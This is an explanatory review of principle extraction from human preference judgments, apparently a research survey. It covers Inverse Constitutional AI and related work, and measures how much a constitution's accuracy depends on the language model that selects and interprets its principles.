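# How Far a Written Principle Depends on the Language Model That Interprets It

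## How principles are extracted from judgments, and where a model does the reading

Principle extraction turns a collection of judgments on particular cases into a few general rules in ordinary language. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) credits the philosopher John Rawls, writing in 1951, with the view that one can summarise a group's moral norms from the patterns in its judgments on different situations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do most of the extraction. One model looks at a set of human judgments and writes candidate rules, such as "select the more polite response". A model then applies those rules to cases, and researchers count how many of the human judgments it matches. Each rule is a principle, a list of principles used together is a constitution, and the model or person that applies a principle to a case is its interpreter.

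So far, people have extracted principles mainly to inspect the data behind chatbots. Companies train and rank chatbots on large collections of human choices between two answers, with no reasons given for the choices. A short list of principles gives a person something to read and object to. But testing the list requires a language model to interpret it, so the score depends on both the wording and the model.

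In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, people's choices between chatbot answers and obtained the principle "Select the response that is more concise and structured". The three pairs of answers and two interpreters below are imaginary.

| Request | Answer A | Answer B | Person chose | Interpreter 1 | Interpreter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
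| How do I descale a kettle? | Two plain sentences | Eight numbered steps | B | A | B |
| What is the capital of Australia? | One line | Three rambling paragraphs | A | A | A |
| Write a poem about autumn | Six lines of free verse | Five rhymed stanzas | B | does not apply | B |

Interpreter 1 reads the principle as mainly about length, and rejects brevity as a standard for poems. Interpreter 2 gives more weight to "structured", and so favours the numbered steps and the regular stanzas. The wording supports both readings, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the principle is any good.

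### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a training method in which people write the principles and a model gives feedback according to them. Findeis and colleagues turned the direction round: they start from the feedback and look for the constitution, and they call the result Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI. They state the problem as an optimisation:

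$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c|\le n\,\}$$

Here $p_o$ is the list of original preferences, $c$ is a constitution of at most $n$ principles, and $p_M(c)$ is the list of preferences that a language model $M$ gives when it applies $c$ to the same pairs. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match.

Under this definition, a good constitution is one from which the model $M$ arrives at the same choices as the people did. The formula does not measure whether a principle is clear, or whether those people had it in mind. If another model replaces $M$, the best $c$ may change even though the human preferences have not. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves room for the model's own interpretation, and they ran a separate experiment on how well one constitution carried over to other models. They also warn that quite different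 constitutions may fit the same data equally well, so a high score does not show that the annotators followed the principles.

Findeis and colleagues find $c$ in five steps. In the first, a model sees one pair of answers with the human choice marked and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it. By default, the model gets two prompts. One asks for likely rules, and the other falsely says that the annotator was looking for bad answers and asks for rules that would find them. They added the second prompt because a single prompt had trouble producing both flattering and unflattering rules.

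At this point the model is guessing at a reason it isn't given. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how the guess can go wrong. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and gets two polite answers, both asking for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one because the shorter one asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, an obvious candidate principle would be that more complete answers are better. The dataset, HelpSteer2, includes annotators' written reasons, so Bell and colleagues have a model derive principles from those. Most preference data has no written reasons, so ICAI has to generate many guesses and filter out the bad ones in later steps.

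The second step turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning near one another, and groups the candidates by k-means clustering. The third step keeps one candidate from each group at random, so the wording that survives depends partly on chance. For example, if "is concise" and "avoids unnecessary detail" fall in the same group, at most one of them is tested.

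The objective first comes into play in the fourth step. A model reads a pair of answers and several principles, and for each principle it votes for the first answer, the second, or "does not apply". The model is instructed to vote on every principle even when unsure. The votes are then compared with the human choices to count how often each principle was right, wrong or inapplicable. The fifth step discards principles that do not help and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top $n$, which was five in the main experiments. This ranking favors principles that apply to many pairs. On 100 pairs, a principle that applies to all of them and is right on 55 scores 10, whereas one that applies to ten and is right on nine scores 8.

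Findeis and colleagues then test the finished constitution by giving a model the whole list in one prompt and having it pick an answer from each pair. They instruct the model to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random where they do not, but they expected it to fill gaps in the list from what it had already learned about human preferences. For experiments on individual users, they wrote a stricter prompt that forbids the model to follow its own opinion.

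Findeis and colleagues tested leaving out the fourth and fifth steps and picking principles at random from the clusters instead. In one dataset they had reversed the human choices, so that the model's usual preferences would point the wrong way. Agreement on that data fell from 66.4% to 40.8%, worse than a coin flip, and on a small synthetic set with reversed labels it fell from 84.4% to 31.1%. Results varied a good deal from run to run, but the average dropped in all four settings they tried. Much of a constitution's quality therefore depends on the step in which a model reads the candidates and votes, and by the time a person sees the list, that model's reading has already determined what is on it.

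### Extractor, interpreter, combination rule

In ICAI one model often does several jobs, which makes it hard to tell which job a result depends on. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) separates three roles. The extractor (the paper's "discoverer") proposes principles from the judgments, the interpreter ("annotator") votes on each case under each principle, and the combination rule ("executor") turns the votes into one verdict. The combination rule can be as simple as a majority count. It can also be another model that receives the constitution as text, as in the final check of ICAI. The second and third roles then merge, and the model gives a verdict without showing how it interpreted each principle.

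Clifford and colleagues ran the procedure on three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. They used 520 pairs for training and 128 for testing from AlpacaEval, and 800 for training and 400 for testing from each of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. Most of the study's averages are over the 18 combinations of dataset and model, with 95% confidence intervals. To offset any bias toward the first answer, the team also presented the pairs with the answers swapped.

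In each configuration, the extractor generated 400 candidate principles and clustering cut them to 100. A greedy search then built a constitution of 30 principles, at each step adding the one that most improved the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs. ICAI's ranking instead scores each principle separately, so it tends to pick near-duplicates. Clifford and colleagues found that the greedy search gave more varied lists with about the same accuracy on new pairs. They also ran a modified procedure, ICAI+, which filters out weak principles early and rewrites marginal ones.

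Within a configuration, the same model proposes the principles and votes on them, so a difference between two configurations mixes the effect of the extractor with that of the interpreter. In a side experiment to isolate the interpreter, Clifford and colleagues sampled ten plain and ten ICAI+ principles from each extractor and had all six models vote on the same texts. The models' votes often differed.

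The model that extracts the principles also affects which principles result. On PRISM, the plain procedure produced a constitution that reproduced 65.7% of the held-out choices with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and 66.0% with GPT-4o-mini, but the two constitutions have little in common. DeepSeek's favours understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's includes inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cashflow. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of runs because the scores matched, so it shows that such divergence can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

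### Coverage and accuracy

Suppose there are $N$ pairs, that $y_i$ is the answer the person chose in pair $i$, and that $v_i$ is the interpreter's vote on that pair under principle $P$, with N/A for "does not apply". Clifford and colleagues define two measures for a single principle:

$$\text{coverage}(P)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i\neq \text{N/A}\}}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}(P)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i=y_i\}}{\#\{i: v_i\neq \text{N/A}\}}$$

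In the opening case, both interpreters apply the same principle to the same three pairs and human choices. Interpreter 1 votes on two of the pairs and is right on one, so the principle has a coverage of 67% and an accuracy of 50%. With Interpreter 2, both figures are 100%. Under the ICAI ranking, the principle scores 1 − 1 = 0 with Interpreter 1, which gives no reason to keep it, and 3 − 0 = 3 with Interpreter 2, the highest possible score on three pairs.

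Reconstruction accuracy is the measure for a whole constitution. It compares the final verdict $\hat{y}_i$, which the combination rule delivers, with the person's choice on all $n$ test pairs:

$$\text{reconstruction accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Every pair needs a verdict, so "does not apply" is not an option here. If the constitution contained only the opening principle, Interpreter 2 would reach 100%. Interpreter 1 would be wrong on the kettle and right on the capital, and its result on the poem would depend on how cases where no principle applies are decided. The majority vote in Clifford and colleagues' study breaks ties in favour of answer A, which is wrong for the poem, so Interpreter 1 would score 33%. With a random choice, as in the ICAI prompt, it would score 50% on average.

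Findeis and colleagues published figures for the real principle, with GPT-4o-mini as interpreter. It applied the principle to 95.5% of 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs and 94.6% of 7,490 PRISM pairs, with accuracies of 42.9% and 42.7%. People therefore more often chose the answer that GPT-4o-mini judged less concise and structured. A nearly opposite principle, which favours the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", had accuracies of 57.1% and 57.7% on the same data, almost exactly the reverse. GPT-4o-mini applied it to about 97% of pairs in both datasets, although it is hard to believe that nearly every pair contains an answer that is too long. Most likely, GPT-4o-mini simply compared lengths both times and gave little weight to "structured", much as Interpreter 1 did. A separate principle favouring numbered lists had accuracies of 62.3% and 71.6% where it applied, so an interpreter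 that gave more weight to "structured" might have scored the opening principle higher. The published totals cannot settle this because they do not show the votes on each pair.

Accuracy can also mislead when a principle covers very few pairs. In the AlpacaEval run with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, the median principle in the plain constitution had 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but median coverage was only 0.4%, or about two of 520 pairs. On held-out pairs, median accuracy was 59.7%, and at least half of the 30 principles applied to almost no pairs.

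### What the judgments are about

All three datasets record which of two chatbot answers somebody liked better. AlpacaEval has 648 pairs of answers to general instructions, each judged by four annotators. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and choose between two models' answers. PRISM comes closest to ethics, with 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people from diverse backgrounds and 21 models, many of them on controversial or value-laden topics. But even in PRISM, someone may prefer an answer about abortion or immigration for its length or politeness, and that preference is not a judgment that some act was wrong.

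The choice also depends on what the models happened to write. Bell and colleagues point out that a principle models already respect will rarely show up in such data. If neither answer is abusive, the choice between them can't show that people object to abuse. A constitution extracted from ordinary chats is therefore likely to contain few principles about safety and harm, however much the annotators care about them.

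Few studies extract principles from moral verdicts, and none seems to have passed plain-language principles from one interpreter to another in the way Clifford and colleagues did. The evidence on transfer comes from preferences between chatbot answers. Perhaps the closest work on moral verdicts is *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), which collected judgments of blame, neutrality or support from 101 people on 300 scenarios, built around six actions that break a rule against killing, deceiving or lawbreaking. Its system groups the actions and learns which circumstances make each more or less acceptable, and a language model helps put those circumstances into words. The system matched most people's judgments about 60% of the time, roughly double the rate from prompting a model directly. It describes how circumstances affect particular actions, which is some way from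 a general principle that a stranger could apply.

*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) uses a Reddit forum where users post personal conflicts and commenters decide who was in the wrong. A language model extracts moral features from the comments, and a logical solver derives the verdict from those features, so the model's interpretation is limited to the first step. An older system, GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, also separated identifying features from reaching a verdict. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it, GenEth learned a principle from professional ethicists' decisions on cases broken down into features such as harm to a patient or respect for autonomy. GenEth then used the principle to compare two options feature by feature. This required no interpretation of the principle's wording, though people could still disagree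 about which features a situation had.

Law is a related case because courts publish both verdicts and reasons. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) tested language models on deriving a general rule from a group of similar precedents, and found that even strong models made the rules too general and invented content. Training on the study's dataset helped considerably.

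## How accuracy changes when another model applies the same principles

Reconstruction accuracy is usually measured with a model that also helped choose the principles. A researcher can find out how much of the score depends on that model by giving the same principles to a different one. Findeis and colleagues did this in 2024, with models that are now several generations old.

### An experiment with reversed preferences

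The ordinary AlpacaEval choices are a poor test of whether an interpreter applies the principles, because language models already tend to prefer the same chatbot answers as most people. GPT-4o agreed with the human choice on 72.6% of pairs when asked simply to pick the better answer, and on 68.5% when given a constitution. Because an interpreter could ignore the principles and still score well, Findeis and colleagues used a version of the data with every human choice reversed. An interpreter that followed its own preferences would score far below 50% on that version.

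In each of six runs, the researchers drew 65 pairs for extracting principles and another 65 for testing, and labeled each pair with its annotators' majority view. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and then GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, applied the same constitutions. The researchers later repeated the reversed version on the whole dataset, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing.

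| Labels | Test pairs | Interpreter | No principles | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Reversed | 65 | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% |

Constitutions more than doubled GPT-4o's score on the reversed labels, but the same constitutions raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's by less than four points, leaving it below 50%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored slightly higher in the larger test, at 54.2%, but this is still close to chance because the sampling error on 324 pairs is about three points. GPT-4o's results also ranged widely between runs, from 53.8% to 72.3%.

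GPT-4o may not have applied the rules one by one. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles that go against a model's usual preferences can bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses the model's choices even on pairs that no principle covers. If GPT-4o had flipped all its unaided choices, it would have scored 72.3%, higher than it did with the constitutions. Agreement also rose to 70.0% when the researchers left near-duplicate principles in the list. This fits their suspicion, since repetition adds no content but pushes the model harder in the same direction. If GPT-4o mostly treated the constitution as a signal to prefer the worse answer, a good score with another model could mean only that that model did the same.

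### Passing one constitution to Claude

For the transfer test, Findeis and colleagues gave the reversed-label constitution that had scored best on its training pairs to two models from a different company, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each model four times with the same constitution. The last column below gives the calculated score each model would have reached by reversing all its unaided choices.

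| Interpreter | No principles | With GPT-4o's constitution | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.15% | 70.00% | 73.85% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.23% | 58.85% | 75.77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.92% | 59.65% | 63.08% |

Findeis's team concluded that the constitution transfers well to Claude, with some loss. Claude Opus scored 35 points higher with the constitution than without it, and Claude Haiku scored 23 points higher, but both scored 10 to 11 points below GPT-4o.

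That loss is hard to measure precisely, because it amounts to about seven answers out of 65. The sampling error on a score near 60% is about six points, and the four repetitions do little to reduce it, since they reused one constitution and gave almost identical results. Haiku's score of 59.65% doesn't match any whole number of pairs out of 65, but it does match 34 out of 57. Eight pairs therefore probably dropped out, perhaps because Haiku gave no usable answer. If those eight counted as wrong, Haiku would have scored 52%.

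### Failing to follow a rule and reading it differently

A principle can lose accuracy when a new model applies it, either because the model can't follow a rule that conflicts with tendencies it learned in training, or because it can follow the rule but interprets the words differently. A more capable model might solve the first problem, but the second could persist even between two very capable models. Fixing it, if that is possible, would mean changing the wording.

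GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have followed its own preferences over the principles. When both models used GPT-4o's constitutions, it scored within about a point of GPT-4o on the original labels but 27 points lower on the reversed labels. If it had misunderstood the principles, its score on the original labels would probably have dropped too, although its own preferences could have matched those labels anyway.

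GPT-3.5-Turbo can follow principles that go against its default choices when the difference between the answers is blatant. Findeis and colleagues also built 30 artificial pairs in which the "preferred" answer was always the false, useless or impolite one. Without principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo got every pair wrong. With a constitution it extracted from the same pairs, it got 84.4% right on average. In real AlpacaEval pairs, both answers are usually decent, so it's much less obvious which one a rule favouring bad answers should pick.

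Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Unlocking Transparent Alignment through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction*, found similar resistance in a control test. GPT-4o rewrote harmful chatbot answers according to one of five principles, and the rewritten answer counted as the preferred one. They then gave the interpreter a constitution unrelated to the data, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs. The interpreter should have picked the rewritten answer 50% of the time, but it did so 62.5% of the time. Henneking and Beger suspect that the model had difficulty choosing harmful text even when told to use no judgment beyond the rules. The test had only 50 pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and they did not try a second interpreter.

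The direction of a model's errors could show whether it was unable to comply with a principle or read it differently. A model that cannot comply will tend to err toward the answer it would have chosen unaided, whereas a model that reads the rule differently will err in both directions. Findeis's team published totals, which don't show the direction of the errors. Haiku came within four points of full reversal, so there is little sign that it had trouble complying. Opus fell 17 points short. Its unaided choices were the closest of the three to people's, so it had to change its answers the most, but it may also have read some of the principles differently.

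### Why the model that chose the principles has an advantage

Some loss is likely even when the second model is just as capable as the first and just as obedient, because of the way the procedure selects principles. Suppose model $M$ tests a set of candidates on the training pairs. One can split the accuracy it measures for a principle $P$ into three parts:

$$s_M(P)=q(P)+h_M(P)+e(P)$$

The first part, $q(P)$, is the average accuracy that competent interpreters would reach over a very large number of pairs. The second, $h_M(P)$, is the gain or loss in accuracy due to the particular way $M$ interprets $P$. The third, $e(P)$, is the chance effect of which pairs were used for training. The procedure measures only the sum of the three, and it keeps the principles with the highest sums.

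Here is an invented example with four candidates. A second model, $N$, has no peculiar habits with any of them.

| Principle | Shared accuracy | $M$'s habit | Luck | Score when $M$ selects | $M$ on new pairs | $N$ on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | −3 | −1 | 58 | 59 | 62 |
| B | 60 | +1 | −2 | 59 | 61 | 60 |
| C | 58 | +5 | +3 | **66** | 63 | 58 |
| D | 56 | −3 | 0 | 53 | 53 | 56 |

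The two models are equally accurate overall, both averaging 59 on new pairs. But the procedure keeps C, which scored 66. When $M$ applies C to new pairs, the score falls to 63 because the luck disappears. When $N$ applies it, the score falls to 58 because $M$'s habit disappears as well. $N$ would have done better with A, which $M$ ranked third. Choosing C was still correct for $M$, which scores higher with it than with the other three.

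More training data reduces the effect of luck on which principles are selected, but not the effect of $M$'s habits in interpreting them. Suppose 100 worthless candidates each apply to every pair and are right half the time. If they vary independently, the best will be right on about 65% of 65 training pairs, but on only about 57% of 324. (Real candidates overlap, which makes the effect smaller.) $M$'s habits still matter with more data because it interprets the thousandth pair much as it did the first. Held-out pairs don't reveal this effect if $M$ is still the interpreter, so a constitution can pass a proper held-out test and still depend heavily on the model that selected it.

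Clifford and colleagues provide a good measure of how much accuracy comes from principles fitting the training pairs by luck. Their greedy search produced constitutions with a majority-vote accuracy of 70.5% in training and 61.5% on held-out pairs, whereas ICAI's ranking went from 66.8% to 62.7%. The greedy search was therefore nearly four points better in training but slightly worse on new pairs. Its biggest fall with plain principles was on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4o-mini went from 69.3% to 56.0%. The interpreter stayed the same in all these comparisons, so they don't measure the effect of an interpreter's habits.

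GPT-4o's votes determined which principles were in the constitution given to Claude, and GPT-4o's training score determined which of the six runs supplied it. This selection may account for some of the 10 or 11 points that Claude lost.

### Extracted hypotheses, passed between models

More complete tests come from a related field, in which models write hypotheses about data instead of principles about preferences. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, gave a model labelled examples and asked it to propose general statements, such as that hotel reviews which mention a special occasion are more likely to be genuine. The same model then tested the statements on further examples. Each statement received a reward for accuracy, plus a bonus if it had been tested only a few times, and the model used the examples that many statements got wrong to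 write new statements. This is close to principle extraction, except that the labels usually record facts, such as whether a review is fake.

Zhou's team holds that a good hypothesis should work for any AI model, or even for a person, and they tested this by crossing three models in both roles: Claude 2.1, Mixtral (from the French company Mistral) and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each extractor learned from 200 examples, and each interpreter applied the single hypothesis with the best training accuracy to 300 test cases. These are the results for fake hotel reviews, where people guess at about chance:

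| Extractor | Claude 2.1 interprets | Mixtral interprets | GPT-3.5-Turbo interprets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Mixtral | 69.7% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.3% | 62.0% | 57.3% |

Accuracy depends far more on the interpreter than on the extractor. Averaged over the three extractors, Claude 2.1 reached 70.8% as interpreter and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 58.2%, whereas the averages for the three extractors lie within about two points of one another. The best result in the grid was 75.3%, which Claude 2.1 reached with a hypothesis that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written and selected. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 57.3% with the same hypothesis.

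A full grid also makes it possible to calculate a home advantage, which is the average score when the extractor and interpreter are the same model minus the average when they differ. In both averages, each model fills each role as often as every other model does, so a generally strong or weak interpreter does not distort the result. The home advantage was −2.9 points for fake reviews, meaning that the models did slightly better with one another's hypotheses. It was −0.1 for guessing which of two headlines drew more clicks and +0.9 for guessing which of two tweets people shared more. With 300 test cases, none of these differences is clearly distinct from zero.

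This is encouraging, but there wasn't much accuracy to lose. On headlines and tweets every combination scored between 53% and 63%, where chance is 50%. For each combination the team reported the better result from two settings for the number of hypotheses the extractor kept, which raises all the figures a little. In a fourth, artificial task, the correct rule was that customers buy shoes in the colour of their shirt. That rule leaves almost nothing to interpret, and it transferred almost perfectly. Seven of the nine combinations scored 98% or more, and the lowest, GPT-3.5-Turbo applying Mixtral's hypothesis, scored 90%.

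Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Meets Data*, extended the method with findings from research papers and had two newer models, GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, apply each other's hypotheses. They used five datasets, covering fake reviews, stories written by AI (two sets), persuasive texts and signs of stress in Reddit posts. They tested each on new cases from the same source and on cases from a different one, which makes 20 changes of model. They describe the hypotheses as transferring effectively, since accuracy rose in four of the 20 and fell by less than five points in another seven. It fell by 5 to 24 points in the other nine.

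In their grid, hypotheses do score higher with the model that generated them than with the other model, by 5.2 points on the different-source tests and 3.6 on the same-source tests. Part of this gap probably comes from selection. For each model and dataset, Liu and colleagues passed on the hypotheses from whichever version of their method had performed best, and on the different-source tests the generating model's scores exactly match the highest that the three versions achieved. The hypotheses were not selected for how well they worked with the other model.

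The 24-point loss may have little to do with how the hypotheses were worded. It occurred when GPT-4o-mini applied Llama's hypotheses about AI-written stories, and the team notes that models tend to recognise their own writing better than other models' writing. Without that case, the different-source home advantage would fall to about three points.

Liu's interpreters also had to decide which of 20 hypotheses were relevant to each case, while Zhou's applied one hypothesis at a time. That could help explain why only one study found that models did better with their own hypotheses, although the models and tasks differed too. A constitution of 30 principles is closer to Liu's setup.

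### Two constitutions with the same score

The evidence on preferences is weaker. Many of the principles in the two PRISM constitutions that Clifford and colleagues picked for their matching scores seem specific to particular conversations. DeepSeek's list rewards "more detailed meal descriptions", and GPT-4o-mini's rewards an answer that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures". The median principle on each list applied to fewer than 8% of the pairs.

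The two constitutions' scores match only when a model reads the whole list of principles and gives a verdict. When the verdict was a majority vote across separate principles, DeepSeek's constitution scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's scored 60.8%. The training scores with a model as judge were also further apart, at 70.9% and 68.1%.

If the team had swapped the lists so that each model applied the other's principles, a drop in accuracy would have suggested that each list suited its own model. Unchanged accuracy could have meant either that both lists contain sound but different principles or that neither model relies much on its list. The second explanation is plausible because so few principles apply to any given pair, and testing it requires a no-principle baseline for each model.

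### The grid that would settle it

To measure transfer properly, researchers would have several models each extract a constitution from the same judgments, then have every model apply every constitution to the same held-out pairs. They would also record each model's accuracy with no principles. Comparing how well a constitution works with the model that produced it and with other models would show how much it depends on that model. Running the tests with both original and reversed labels would help to distinguish models that fail to follow the rules from models that interpret them differently. Each combination would also need several runs, given how much GPT-4o's results varied in the experiment with reversed labels.

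None of the preference studies here has run that full grid of extractors and interpreters. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only extractor, with up to four interpreters, and their two Claude entries rest on a single constitution. Clifford and colleagues tested six models on three datasets, with each model applying its own principles. They also exchanged sampled principles among all six models, but this produced votes rather than accuracy figures by extractor and interpreter. The grids by Zhou's and Liu's teams are complete, but they concern hypotheses with checkable labels. In both, the model that wrote the hypotheses also selected them, so any advantage a model has with its own hypotheses could come from either writing or selecting them. To separate the two, one model would have to propose the candidates and another would have to choose among them. With six models, that would require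 216 combinations of proposer, selector and interpreter for each dataset.

Clifford's team estimates that each run of judging with a finished constitution took about 1,000 model calls, and that the roughly 350,000 calls behind their published results cost $250. Pairing each of six extractors with each of six interpreters on three datasets makes 108 combinations, of which they have already run 18. The other 90 would cost around $65 at the same average price. Larger models would cost more, and these studies don't include them. The newest interpreters they use are GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, both small models. Stronger interpreters would probably be better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at following a rule they are inclined against, but these results give no reason to expect that they would also agree on what the rule means.

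## What the wording adds to the model's own judgment

An interpreter that shares the judges' preferences can score well without using the principles, as the ordinary AlpacaEval choices showed. Suppose people chose the politer answer in 80% of pairs, and a model given no principle picks the politer answer nearly every time. With the principle "select the more polite response", the model will match people on about 80% of pairs, but it would do almost as well without it.

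### The no-principle baseline

Researchers can measure what the wording adds by scoring the same interpreter on the same held-out pairs with and without a principle and taking the difference. Findeis and colleagues built two sets of 30 pairs, in addition to the artificial pairs that favoured false, useless or impolite answers, which show that this difference depends on how much room the model has to improve. One set favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, as GPT-3.5-Turbo already does without a constitution. The other favoured arbitrary preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Constitutions clearly raised agreement on the arbitrary set. They could add little on the set that already suited the model, and the results there varied more.

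The arbitrary set is the easiest to interpret because a model has no particular reason to share its tastes, so almost all accuracy above 50% must come from the constitution. Real preference data is rarely like this. A principle may describe the judges' taste perfectly and still add nothing because the interpreter already has the same taste. A gain of zero therefore shows that this interpreter did not need the principle, not that the principle is wrong.

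The same accuracy with and without a principle can also hide many changed votes. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, count two kinds of change separately. The rescue rate $r$ is the share of the model's unaided errors that the added text corrects. The corruption rate $k$ is the share of its unaided correct answers that the text spoils. If the unaided accuracy is $a$, then

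$$\text{change in accuracy}=r(1-a)-k\,a$$

In one study, nine models labeled online posts as toxic or not, first with only the name of the task and then with definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. The additions corrected 34.8% of the models' errors, and errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, correcting that share of errors would add about seven points, but the gain would disappear if the additions also made 8.7% of its correct labels wrong.

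### Measuring the gain in bits

Accuracy also ignores how sure the interpreter is. If a principle raises a model's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 95%, the model has learned something from it, but its vote stays the same. Information theory can measure this change. In Claude Shannon's classical definition, the information that one thing carries about another is how much it reduces the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited powers of inference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that under this definition an encrypted message carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, since an unlimited reader could crack the code, even though an ordinary reader would learn nothing from the encrypted version. They therefore define information for a reader with limited powers of inference.

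In their definition, a reader is a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that it is able to use. Let $X$ be a pair of answers and $Y$ the judges' verdict on it. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average prediction loss it can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the verdict $y$ after seeing the pair $x$, and $\inf$ picks the best rule in the set. With logarithms to base 2, the loss comes out in bits. A reader that gives the right verdict a probability of 50% loses one bit, and a reader that is certain and right loses none. What the principle $P$ adds is the drop in this loss when the reader gets the principle as well:

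$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(P\to Y\mid X)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X,P)$$

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional measure of this kind to quantify what one variable adds beyond another. In a simple example, two interpreters each give the right verdict the same probability on every pair.

| | Probability without principle | Probability with principle | Loss without | Loss with | Gain |
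|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.15 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Interpreter 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |

Interpreter 1 makes the better predictions with the principle, but the principle improves Interpreter 2's predictions about 21 times as much. If researchers reported only the final results, Interpreter 1's would suggest that the principle works well.

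The gain depends on the reader by definition, because $\mathcal{V}$ appears in every term, so a principle has no single value in bits. Xu and colleagues show that processing can create usable information, as decrypting a message does even though it adds no facts. Similarly, a clearer wording could raise the gain for one reader and leave another's unchanged. A stronger reader may also gain less than a weak one, since it needs less help.

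Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore its extra input, which guarantees that the average gain is never negative. Chatbots don't reliably meet this condition when used as $\mathcal{V}$, because anything in the prompt can affect the output. If a principle lowers a model's probability for the right verdict from 0.90 to 0.60, the gain is −0.58 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that even in the standard theory, the gain on a single case can be negative when the model would predict better by ignoring its input.

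A principle is also the same text for every pair, so it would add nothing for a reader already fitted to the judgments. The measure therefore makes sense only for a reader that could not learn the judgments directly, such as a frozen model. It also matters which rules count as part of the reader. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains both a model and its mirror image, with every verdict reversed, then the baseline on reversed labels is already high, and GPT-4o's large gain in the flipped-label experiment disappears. One way around the problem is to mix two sets of judgments, one the exact reverse of the other, and give the interpreter each pair with the principle for its set. Without the principle, the interpreter could not tell which set a pair came from, so its loss could not fall below one bit, and any reduction below that would come from the wording.

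The preference studies report votes, but the formula needs probabilities. Asking a model how confident it is would probably be a bad substitute, because when Casanova and colleagues gave models a definition from a different dataset, the models changed their labels without lowering their stated confidence. It would be better to use the probabilities that some models expose for each possible output, or to ask for the same vote many times. Confident mistakes also lower the measure sharply. An interpreter that gives the right verdict a probability of 0.001 loses about 10 bits on that pair, which cancels a gain of 0.68 bits on each of 14 others.

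### Control tests

A gain over the baseline shows that adding the principle helped, but not necessarily because of its meaning. The baseline prompt is a request for the better answer, while the prompt with a constitution includes an instruction to follow rules, which alone could change the model's votes. Control tests replace the principle with altered versions and compare the scores. The invented percentages below show how two interpreters with nearly the same accuracy might differ in these tests.

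| Text in the prompt | Model K | Model L | What the test can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 68% | 52% | The model's own taste explains the score |
| "Select the more concise response" | 74% | 73% | |
| Irrelevant: "Prefer green to blue" | 73% | 53% | Any rule in the prompt would have helped |
| Shuffled: "response concise the select more" | 74% | 66% | The vocabulary is enough without the sentence |
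| Paraphrase: "Choose the answer that wastes fewer words" | 69% | 72% | The gain depends on these particular words |
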